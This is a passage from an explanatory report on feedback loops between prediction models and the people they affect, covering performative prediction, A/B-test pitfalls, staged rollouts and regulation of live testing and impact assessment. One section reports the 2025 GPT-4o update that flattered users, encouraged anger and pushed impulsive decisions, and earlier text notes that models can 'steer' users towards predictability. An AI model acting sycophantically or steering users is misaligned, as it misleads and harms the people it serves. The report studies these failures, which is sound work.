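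For models with many parameters, crossing the threshold can make a stable model extremely hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one just above the threshold is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly, as in the watch-time example. They also proved that any method that relies on retraining can need exponentially many rounds. These are worst-case results. The watch-time forecast has only one parameter, and anyone who knows the formula can solve it by hand at any sensitivity except exactly 1.

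Hardt proposes controlling strong feedback by penalising large forecasts during retraining. With a sensitivity of 1.2 and a penalty that divides each new forecast by 1.5, the forecasts settle at 33.3 minutes. People then watch for 50 minutes, so the forecast is a third too low. Such forecasts may still be useful to a platform that only ranks videos, because it doesn't need exact watch times. If all videos have the same sensitivity, their order matches their intrinsic appeal, which Hardt calls the stable signal.

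If sensitivities differ, the videos can be ranked in the wrong order. A video with a sensitivity of 1.3 that people would watch for 8 minutes without promotion settles at 40, above the 10-minute video, which settles at 33.3. Anagnostides and colleagues add that heavier penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable models along with the instability.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A stable model fits the data it brings about, but another model might fit its own resulting data better. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. They show the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, the chance of heads might be 70%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast chance of heads exceeds 50%.

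| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (right before release) | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal forecast has the smallest average error even though it is wrong about the chance of heads by ten percentage points. It makes heads more likely, which makes individual tosses easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that built its users' response into a test and then chose the model with the least error might therefore choose one that makes its users more predictable.

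The difference between stable and optimal models matters less when users respond weakly, because the two lie close together. They can be far apart when the response is strong, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite worst cases in which a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

Two hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* show why a model's accuracy after deployment is a poor measure of its benefit. Some hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon return after discharge, so that staff can give them extra help. If the help works, the patients stay well and the predictions look wrong. Other models estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks right.

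A test that included the doctors' response but scored only accuracy would rank the second model above the first. Modelling the response lets a tester forecast the outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. A tester who has the distribution map could just as easily compare the number of deaths under each model.

### Measuring the response

The most direct way to measure a response is to vary the forecast at random. The video platform could set a video's forecast to 9 minutes for a random half of its users and 11 minutes for the other half. The first group would watch for 14.5 minutes on average and the second for 15.5. Raising the forecast by two minutes would therefore increase watching by one minute, a sensitivity of 0.5.

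Measuring the response to small variations in the forecast takes many users. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, estimating the sensitivity to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 20,000 people in each group. If the platform used forecasts of 5 and 15 minutes instead, about 800 people in each group would be enough, but they would receive worse recommendations. Interference between the groups could also hide a strong response. If two groups of drivers saw different forecasts but shared the same roads, both would experience the same traffic.

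A company that did not randomise may still be able to learn from its records how its predictions affected outcomes, if it kept both. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the old prediction as one more input when predicting the outcome. The method fails if the prediction was always a smooth, fixed function of the other inputs. Suppose each video has a known appeal, and its watch time is that appeal plus half the predicted watch time. Once retraining has settled, every prediction is twice the appeal, so a video with an appeal of 10 has a predicted and actual watch time of 20. The records would look the same if predictions had no effect and people watched each video for twice its appeal. A feedback loop that has settled is therefore hard to detect from the records.

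Cutoffs can make the response to a prediction easier to measure. Some American school districts give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Students just above and just below it are nearly identical, but only one group gets the support, so a difference in their graduation rates shows its effect. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of a jump at the threshold in Wisconsin's public schools. But the theory assumes a continuous response, so the jump also makes it harder to apply.

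Retraining can serve as an experiment. Hardt shows that three successive forecasts are enough to recover the sensitivity when the response is linear. If the forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, the changes are 5 and 2.5, so the sensitivity is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The platform could skip the remaining rounds and deploy 20. If the sensitivity were 1.2, the platform could use the same calculation to detect runaway growth after two deployments, when the forecast was still 36.4.

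A developer can also search for a better model without estimating how users would respond to every possible one. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method that deploys two slightly different versions of a model, one to each half of the population, and then moves towards the version with the smaller loss. If a platform forecast 14 minutes of viewing for one half and 16 for the other, and people then watched for 17 and 18 minutes, the errors would be 3 and 2, so the platform should raise its forecast. Because the method compares losses after people have responded, it moves towards the optimal model and not just a stable one. It can get stuck before reaching the optimal model if the performative risk has several low points.

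All these methods become harder as the number of parameters grows, because there are more ways to vary the model. Researchers therefore often assume a form for the response. They commonly assume that people know the model and change their data whenever doing so brings them a net benefit, as when a loan applicant opens extra credit lines. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that conclusions from this assumption can be fragile. In one example, retraining converges if everyone behaves this way, but no stable model exists if even a small fraction of people do not.

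Assuming the wrong form for users' response can still work better than assuming none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic in which a simple but inaccurate model of the response finds a better predictor than a more flexible method does when data are scarce. The advantage fades as data accumulate, because the model's inaccuracy remains.

### Outside drift and memory

The original theory assumes that data change only because of the model and that the same model always produces the same data. Several 2026 papers relax these assumptions.

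Lee and Zrnic add changes that the model does not cause, such as seasons or new competitors. In their framework, a share α of the data comes from an outside source and the rest depends on the model. This weakens the feedback, because the factor by which errors shrink or grow in each round of retraining is multiplied by 1 − α. If a quarter of the data does not depend on the model, a factor of 1.2 becomes 0.9, and retraining converges.

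The drawback is that the stable model moves whenever the outside source does. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 and the fixed part of the watch time rises by a minute each round. The retrained forecast eventually stays two minutes below the outcome. Lee and Zrnic simulated both effects with credit data on 30,000 people. A larger outside share helped retraining when the outside source stayed fixed, but hurt it when the source changed at random in every round.

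Drift also distorts the measured response. If the fixed part of the watch time rises from 10 to 11 after the first deployment, the three forecasts are 10, 15 and 18.5. Hardt's calculation then gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a stable forecast of 26.7, instead of the true values of 0.5 and 22. A developer could avoid this error by randomly assigning different forecasts to two groups in the same round, because both groups would experience the same drift.

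Another difficulty is that what someone listens to today may depend on years of recommendations, not just on the current model. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on every model deployed so far. They prove that a large family of common learning methods still achieves a kind of stability, meaning that the deployed models, averaged over time, do about as well as any single fixed model would have done on the same data.

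This guarantee needs no assumption about how people respond, but it is weak. Farina and Perdomo discuss an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is always wrong. Retraining on the average of all past outcomes brings the forecasts close to one half, which satisfies the guarantee, but each forecast is still wrong by about a half. The guarantee also extends to several companies whose models affect one another, although their individual forecasts may still behave chaotically, as in the work by Piliouras and Yu described earlier.

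A stability check compares models on the same data. Had the company used a different model throughout, people would have responded differently and produced different data, so the check also holds their response fixed. It can show that the company has no reason to retrain, but not how a different model would have performed in use.

Training data can also serve as a system's memory, as when developers train language models partly on text generated by earlier models. Hardt considers an idealised case in which each new model perfectly reproduces the mixture it learned from. If 10% of each round's text is fresh human writing and the developer discards old text, the difference between the model's output and human writing shrinks by 10% a round, reaching a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds new text in the same proportions, the difference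 still shrinks towards zero, but reaching a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds. A proof that a loop eventually settles may therefore have little practical use without an estimate of how long that takes.

### Knowing the response before release

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes knowledge that testers lack. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, observe that a developer who knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it could retrain a model as often as they liked without deploying it. But the data that a model brings about normally appear only after deployment. Randomised forecasts, successive retraining and paired models all require real people to respond to a live system.

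The objection also applies to the experiments in this literature. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but wrote the applicants' response themselves, as a formula that shifts certain features in proportion to the model's parameters. Lee and Zrnic did much the same. Such simulations can confirm what follows from an assumed response, but they provide no evidence that actual borrowers respond that way.

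The objection is less serious for a company that is updating an existing product, because its earlier releases have already produced data. Even a rough limit on the sensitivity can make an isolated test useful for predicting what will happen after release. Suppose the platform currently forecasts 15 minutes, people watch for 17.5, and past experiments suggest that the sensitivity is no greater than 0.5 in either direction. If the platform raises its forecast to 17, watch time will move by at most one minute, to between 16.5 and 18.5. The new forecast will therefore be wrong by at most a minute and a half, which the company can work out before release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses limits of this kind to rule out bad models without deploying them.

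The range widens in proportion to the size of the change. For a forecast of 40, it would run from 5 to 30 minutes, which would be little help. Lucas's objection also applies again here, because the limit on the sensitivity came from people's responses to earlier models. A redesign that changes what users believe about the algorithm could change the sensitivity, since beliefs alone changed people's behaviour in the music-player experiment.

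Sensitivity can also change because a product grows. Morgenstern noticed that a monopoly's forecast affects the world more than one of several competing forecasts does. If one driver in a hundred uses a navigation app, its advice barely affects traffic, and a careful experiment would correctly find a sensitivity near zero. If half of all drivers later use it, the same advice could jam the recommended road. The developer could try to calculate this effect in advance from the road's capacity and the share of drivers who follow the app. Engineers can work out the capacity, but the developer may have to learn as the app spreads how many drivers will follow its advice and whether they will keep following it after a few jams.

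## The case for testing in live use, in stages and under control

A developer who cannot calculate how many drivers will follow a navigation app's advice can release the app to a few drivers and count how many follow it. Advocates of live testing apply the same reasoning to adaptive algorithms in general, because developers can observe how real people respond instead of having to model their responses. Starting with few users and being able to reverse the release also limits the damage if people respond badly. The method works to the extent that a small, brief release resembles a full one, and most of its difficulties come from the differences between the two.

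### From shadow running to full release

A cautious release can begin with shadow running, in which the company sends a copy of its live traffic to the new version but still gives users the old version's outputs. For example, a bank could have a new credit model score every applicant for a month while the old model made the decisions. The bank would learn how often the two models disagree and whether the new one fails on unusual applications, but not how applicants respond to the new model's decisions, because they never receive them. Shadow running is therefore still an isolated test, although it uses the most recent inputs possible.

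In a staged release, a growing share of users receives the new version, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then half, then everyone. This is when the feedback loop between the new version and its users first operates. The company checks the results at each stage and can return to the old version. Small stages can miss rare harms. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, a stage of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone it harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same fault would have harmed about 5,000 of them.

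Within a stage, companies often choose at random which users get the new version and compare them with users who keep the old one. Without this randomised comparison, called an A/B test, a company that saw complaints rise after a release could not tell whether the new version or a holiday weekend had caused the rise.

Monitoring has to continue after the comparison ends, because users keep adapting. If something goes wrong, the company can roll back to the earlier version. Rollback restores the software but not users' old habits, and the data they generated with the new version remain. If the company later retrains on those data, some of the unwanted behaviour may return.

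An automatic halt stops a system when a measurement crosses a preset limit, without waiting for a person. A rule that paused either bookseller's program once its price had doubled would have stopped the runaway Amazon prices after about three rounds, even if nobody understood the loop. The limit is hard to choose. Suppose a company's daily complaints follow a bell curve. A halt set two standard deviations above the average would go off by chance about once every six weeks. At three standard deviations, false alarms would come about once every two years, but a real problem would have to grow larger before it triggered the halt.

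### Comparisons that mislead

Suppose an online marketplace has 1,000 buyers this week, each of whom will buy one item whatever the site displays. The marketplace promotes a random half of its listings. Promoted listings make 550 sales and the others make 450, so the test shows a 22% advantage (550/450 = 1.22). But promotion only moved 50 sales from the other listings to the promoted ones, and promoting every listing would leave total sales at 1,000.

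The randomisation was sound, but promoting one listing reduced the sales of another, and this interference caused the error. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines the global treatment effect, which is usually what a company wants to know, as the difference in performance between giving every user the new algorithm and giving every user the old one. In the marketplace that difference is zero. The 22% measures the advantage of being promoted while half the competition is not, which could help a seller decide whether to pay for promotion but does not measure the effect on the marketplace's total sales.

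The marketplace could randomise by group instead. If buyers shop only in their own city, it could promote every listing in half the cities and none in the others, and the two sets of cities would correctly show no difference on average. However, the estimate would be less precise. If there are 20 cities and each city's weekly sales vary by about 10% for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a real improvement of 5%.

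The site can avoid dividing the market by randomising by period, promoting everything on some days and nothing on others. But one day's promotion can affect the next day's sales. Suppose the site normally makes 1,000 sales a day, and each day's promotion only leads 100 people to buy a day earlier than planned. If promotion runs on alternate days, promoted days have 1,100 sales and the others have 900. Promotion again appears to raise sales by 22%, although nobody has bought anything extra. Alternating by week would shrink the false advantage to about 3%, because daily sales would differ from 1,000 only on the first day of each week, but it would also leave far fewer periods to compare.

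### Shared training data and slow effects

Interference can also pass through training data, even if users never meet or compete. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) examines tests in which two recommenders learn from the pooled behaviour of all users. Each recommender's performance then depends partly on data the other generated, a problem the paper calls symbiosis bias.

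This bias can make the better algorithm look worse in a test. Suppose a music service's current recommender gets 10 plays per 100 recommendations. A new version uses a tenth of its recommendations for unfamiliar songs. These get only 5 plays per 100, but the data from them raises the rate for its other recommendations to 12. If everyone had the new version, it would get 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 5 = 11.3 plays per 100. In a test with pooled data, the old version uses the same data without having to recommend unfamiliar songs, so it gets 12. The company would keep the old version, and its rate would drift back towards 10 once the test ended and the new version stopped supplying data.

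Brennan studies three remedies: randomising clusters, training each algorithm only on data from its own users, and dividing both the users and the catalogue between the algorithms. All three reduced the bias to some extent but caused new problems. For example, if a new version goes to 1% of users and trains only on their behaviour, it has a hundredth of the data it would have after full release, so it may look worse than it is. Brennan also found the bias in a large A/B test on a global recommender system.

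*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each record, using an additional model that estimates how likely the record is to appear in each group's data. In the music example, the old version almost never recommends unfamiliar songs, so records of those songs would count for very little in its training. If the additional model's estimates were good, the old version would lose most of the benefit it gets from the new version's data.

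Even a comparison without interference can end too soon. Suppose a new feed immediately increases visits by 5%, but its sensational content then drives away an extra 1% of users each week. A two-week test would favour the new feed. By the fifth week visits would be slightly below their original level, and after a year they would be 38% below it. Companies can keep a small group on the old version for months to detect such effects. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor did, has no time for this between releases and would have to look for slow effects across many versions.

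### Measuring an algorithm's response on Reddit

The r/worldnews experiment described earlier shows what outsiders can learn about a company's algorithm from a live test. Matias had no access to Reddit's internal data. His program posted the fact-checking messages on unreliable articles, then recorded each article's position in the forum's top 300 every four minutes for seven hours.

Readers responded to the messages. Matias estimated that the fact-checking message could lead to 27 more comments a day containing a link, on a forum where such articles received 494 comments a day. The effect on the ranking was too small to detect in an article's first minutes, peaked shortly after the first hour and then faded. His registered analysis used only the best position each article reached, so it was poorly suited to detecting a temporary effect.

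It also left out interference between articles. Suppose a message pushes one article from tenth place to eleventh, and an article without a message moves up from eleventh to tenth. The gap between them changes by two places, although the message lowered the first article by only one. The later analysis adjusted for how many other articles with messages were in the ranking at each moment, but Matias cautions that some of the estimated drop may still reflect other articles moving up.

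The mechanism is also uncertain. Discussions with the fact-checking message averaged 12 comments, compared with 61 in the group without a message. Fewer comments might have lowered an article's rank, or a lower rank might have meant that fewer people saw the article and commented.

Reddit changed its ranking algorithm early in the study, and Matias discarded the discussions from before 7 December 2016. His ranking data cover only 516 articles from January and February 2017. The experiment corrected a mistaken forecast, but its result comes from one system at one time. Matias writes that one experiment cannot provide general guidance about other algorithms.

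### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, encouraged their anger and pushed them towards impulsive decisions. This happened even though OpenAI had fixed tests, expert testers, live comparisons and a way to reverse the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how.

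The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that guided the model's training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, after talking with the model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the favourable test results rather than these testers' impressions.

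The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

This case suggests that contact with real users is not enough to expose a fault. OpenAI judged its live comparison by ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. Users' ratings had also helped train the model, so the comparison favoured some of the same behaviour as the training. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

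OpenAI also did little staging after the A/B test, releasing the new version to everyone in about a day. The two days of monitoring came afterwards. The full release revealed the fault quickly but exposed every user to it. A slower rollout might have revealed it while affecting fewer people, if OpenAI had looked beyond the ratings. An isolated test with a fixed set of prompts that invite flattery could have revealed it without affecting any users.

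After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. By 2026 it was running the replays described earlier. These changes add checks before live use, which suggests that OpenAI did not conclude from the episode that live comparisons could replace such checks.

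### Trading rules and circuit breakers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring controlled live use by law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test a new algorithm in an environment separate from the one in which they trade. Before deploying it, they must also set limits on the number of financial instruments it trades; the price, value and number of its orders; the positions it builds up; and the number of trading venues it uses. The regulation's preamble calls for such caution even if the algorithm has already succeeded on another venue, where other traders may have responded differently.

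RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders but not undo completed trades. Once a year, firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. That test measures capacity and must not affect live trading, so it shows little about how rivals would react. The limits at deployment help because they keep the algorithm's trading small while its effect on other traders is still unknown.

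In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) treated RTS 6 as current law. It suggested that these firms consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warned that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, an algorithm that increased its order size by 1% a week would place orders 68% larger after a year, although no single week's change would look important.

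ESMA also expects firms to guard against loops inside their own programs. A program that carries out a large order usually slices it into many small ones. If the firm checks only the size of each slice, a program stuck in a loop could keep sending acceptable slices long after it should have stopped. In the briefing, ESMA therefore asks firms to check the running total as well.

A kill function stops one firm's orders, but a sudden price movement may come from several firms' programs responding to one another, as in the 2010 flash crash. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which halt or restrict trading when prices move too far too quickly, without anyone having to identify the responsible program. But traders can respond to the circuit breaker itself, for instance by rushing to sell when they expect a halt.

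ESMA proposed new EU rules on circuit breakers in 2025. Markets Media reported that the rules would streamline how trading venues set circuit breakers and what they disclose to the public. ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission, which had three months to decide whether to endorse it.

### Live testing under the AI Act and at the FDA

The EU's AI Act regulates live tests of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026) lists the extended testing provisions as applicable from 2 August. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the conditions for these tests.

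A company that wants to test such a system on people before putting it on the market must send a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and they can withdraw at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. It must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the harm or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

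These conditions suit a hiring tool whose mistakes quickly become apparent, but they fit slow feedback less well. A year may be too short to see whether applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the tool, whether the employer retrains it on those CVs, and what the retrained version does. The rules also cover tests before a system reaches the market, not the routine experiments companies run on products already in use.

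Companies can also test under a regulator's supervision in a regulatory sandbox. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives 2 August 2027 as the new deadline for member states to establish national sandboxes. The amendments also provide for an EU-level sandbox, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after release and throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This comes close to a duty to look for feedback loops. But most companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product legislation. Systems in sensitive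 uses that are already on the market by the 2027 date generally have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. That could lead to disputes about systems that change through use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with medical devices that their makers keep improving. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, final guidance, August 2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their impact will be. The FDA reviews this plan with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again each time, but some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

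A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a skin cancer detection program every year, provided that each version met a fixed standard of accuracy. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder to lower after a disappointing result. But if the manufacturer checks accuracy only on stored images, it still tests each update in isolation. Doctors might come to rely on the program and examine patients less carefully, and tests on stored images would not detect this.

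### Consent, lasting harm and effects of scale

Live testing makes users into experimental subjects, and it may also affect people who aren't users. In the marketplace example, sellers without promotion lost 50 sales because of a test they might never have heard of. If a navigation app sends its test group down a quiet street, the residents get more traffic, and asking only the app's users for consent would leave them out.

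An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waived individual informed consent for the Reddit experiment. Matias therefore sought the community's consent and developed the hypothesis with its leaders over several months. This gave the leaders a say in the experiment, but it could not do the same for every subscriber.

Informed consent can also affect a test's results. People who know they are testing a new version may behave differently from later users, as the music-player experiment suggests, and volunteers for an early release may be unusually enthusiastic or skilled. Both problems make it harder to apply the results to everyone else, but neither is a good reason to hide a risky test from its participants.

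Small stages reduce the number of people harmed, but they don't make an individual harm less severe. If a music recommender performs badly for a week, its users lose little. But if a test leads a doctor to withdraw treatment or a chatbot to encourage someone's self-harm, rolling back the system may not repair the damage. When such harm is possible, live use is a poor way to find a fault that an isolated test or a simulation could have found. The AI Act's condition about reversible outputs reflects this concern, but a company that reverses a decision can't always undo what a person did because of it.

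Other effects appear only when most people have the new version. In the earlier example, each sharer spreads a rumour to an average of 0.9 others with the old design and 1.1 with the redesign. The table shows what happens if the company releases the redesign in stages to people spread evenly through the network.

| Share of users with the redesign | Average number of new sharers per sharer | Average total reach of a rumour |
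|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10 people |
| 10% | 0.92 | 12.5 people |
| 25% | 0.95 | 20 people |
| 40% | 0.98 | 50 people |
| More than 50% | More than 1 | Can spread until it runs out of new people |

An A/B test would show the same 22% increase in sharing at every stage before full release, so a company that relied on it would have no reason to expect anything unusual at the next stage. The company could see a warning in the total reach of rumours, but it would have no unaffected group for comparison, because everyone belongs to the same network. A rise in reach from 10 people to 12.5 could also be the result of a busy news week.

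A model of how rumours spread would make the early stages more informative. In this example, one divided by the total reach falls in a straight line, from 0.10 before the release to 0.08 when 10% of users have the redesign. At that rate it reaches zero, which marks the threshold, when half of users have it. A company that knew this relationship and had measured the reach accurately could therefore predict the threshold when only 10% of its users had the redesign.

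## The case for impact and risk assessment alongside testing

The company in the rumour example could use a good model of the network to predict when rumours would start to spread without limit. It would still have to find out whom the rumours would hurt and how badly, and decide who would have the authority to stop the release. Supporters of impact and risk assessment want companies and public agencies to settle such questions before release and return to them while the system is in use.

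Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which police used to decide whom to watch, shows what a test can leave out. According to Matias and Wright, the software gave priority to people who had more contact with the police, and officers then sought those people out, which created more contact. The system included Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez because he had been injured in a drive-by shooting. In March 2017 immigration agents detained him at home, although he had no criminal record, and he spent ten months in prison. A programmer who checked that the software ranked people by police contact could have found nothing wrong, but an impact assessor would have had to ask who else might act on the list, what could happen to the people on it, and how they could get off it.

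Impact assessment starts with the people a system may affect, while risk assessment starts with a particular harm. For the navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street, an impact assessor should notice the residents, and a risk assessor could then estimate how often the extra traffic would delay an ambulance and how seriously. Without the impact assessment, everyone might overlook the risk to ambulances. The labels overlap in practice. Canada's government, for example, calls its Algorithmic Impact Assessment a "mandatory risk assessment tool".

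### From environmental statements to algorithms

US federal agencies have long had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, adapts this process to software that public agencies use to make decisions. An agency would publish a list of its systems, assess their likely effects on different communities, invite public comments and give outside researchers access after deployment. If the assessment was inadequate, people could go to an oversight body or a court to stop the agency from using the system.

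The agency would do most of this before committing to a system, whether or not it paid for the system. In New Orleans, the company Palantir gave the police its data analysis software free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the agreement lapse after journalists revealed it.

Reisman and colleagues also wanted agencies to define a system more broadly than its software, which would include the people in a feedback loop. An assessor of a program that scores defendants, for example, must understand how police officers and judges influence its inputs and interpret its outputs. Their suggested timetable suits adaptive algorithms less well. They proposed renewing each assessment at a regular interval, such as every two years, with only a minimal update if nothing significant had changed. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes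 was, could go through about 3,500 versions in two years.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares impact assessments in fields such as privacy, human rights and the environment. It identifies ten components they share, including who carries out the assessment, what triggers it, whom the assessors consult and how people can obtain redress. The report does not recommend a single arrangement, because the right one depends on the system and the people it affects.

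Data & Society's most useful distinction is between an impact, which an assessor measures, and a harm, which someone suffers. In a hiring program, a difference in error rates between men and women is an impact, and losing a job unfairly is a harm. An organisation can improve the measurement without reducing the harm. Data & Society also points out that a system can do harm while working exactly as specified. Facial recognition that never made a mistake could still deter people from joining a protest, and accuracy tests would not detect that effect.

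### What the current instruments require

Canada has the most detailed public questionnaire. In the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, federal officials answer 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of that maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 safeguard points has 15% deducted from its risk score.

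Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III. Under the 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but not at Levels I and II. Level IV systems also needed approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but higher levels still require more human involvement and expert review.

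The questionnaire covers part of the feedback loop. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the algorithm will keep learning in use, whether anyone will monitor the changes, whether it connects to other IT systems and whether criminals might exploit it. It has no question about how ordinary applicants will adapt, for instance by learning which words speed up a benefit claim. Together, the questions about the algorithm contribute at most 15 of the 169 points.

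The amendments may help departments notice such effects later. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to correct problems. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the adopted changes strengthened testing and monitoring.

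Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks that arise from the design of their services or from how people use them. These include risks to children and to people's mental health. The companies must consider how their recommender systems, deliberate manipulation and the rapid spread of illegal content affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms.

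The EU's AI Act divides risk and impact assessment between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse and those that monitoring reveals after release. This duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Article 27 requires some organisations that use these systems, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

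Article 15 of the Act mentions feedback loops by name. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must minimise the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This covers the policing software described earlier if it keeps learning from the patrols it directs, but not cases where people adapt to a model that stays the same. The EU has postponed these duties, along with the other high-risk requirements described earlier, to 2027 and 2028.

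Organisations anywhere can also follow ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary standard that ISO published in May 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It gives guidance on assessing how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains when to carry out the assessment.

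| Instrument | Users' responses and changing use | Interaction with other systems | When to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's tool | Continued learning and malicious exploitation | Connections to other IT systems | At the start of design, before launch, on a schedule, and when functions or scope change |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Use of the service, manipulation and rapid spread | Automated exploitation, such as by bots | Every year, and before adding functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
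| AI Act, Article 9 | Foreseeable misuse and evidence from monitoring | Included in the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse | Continuously, with regular reviews |
| AI Act, Article 27 | How long and how often the system will run, and whom it may affect | No explicit requirement | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Foreseeable misuse | Complexity of the deployment environment | At design, at deployment, and after significant changes in use, data or legal context |

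An organisation could comply with any of the legal instruments in the table without writing down how users' responses will change the system's later outputs. Most triggers for a new assessment also depend on someone noticing a change. A company's staff know when they rewrite its algorithm, but unless they have already decided what to measure, they may not notice when millions of users gradually change what it does.

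### Patterns an assessor can look for

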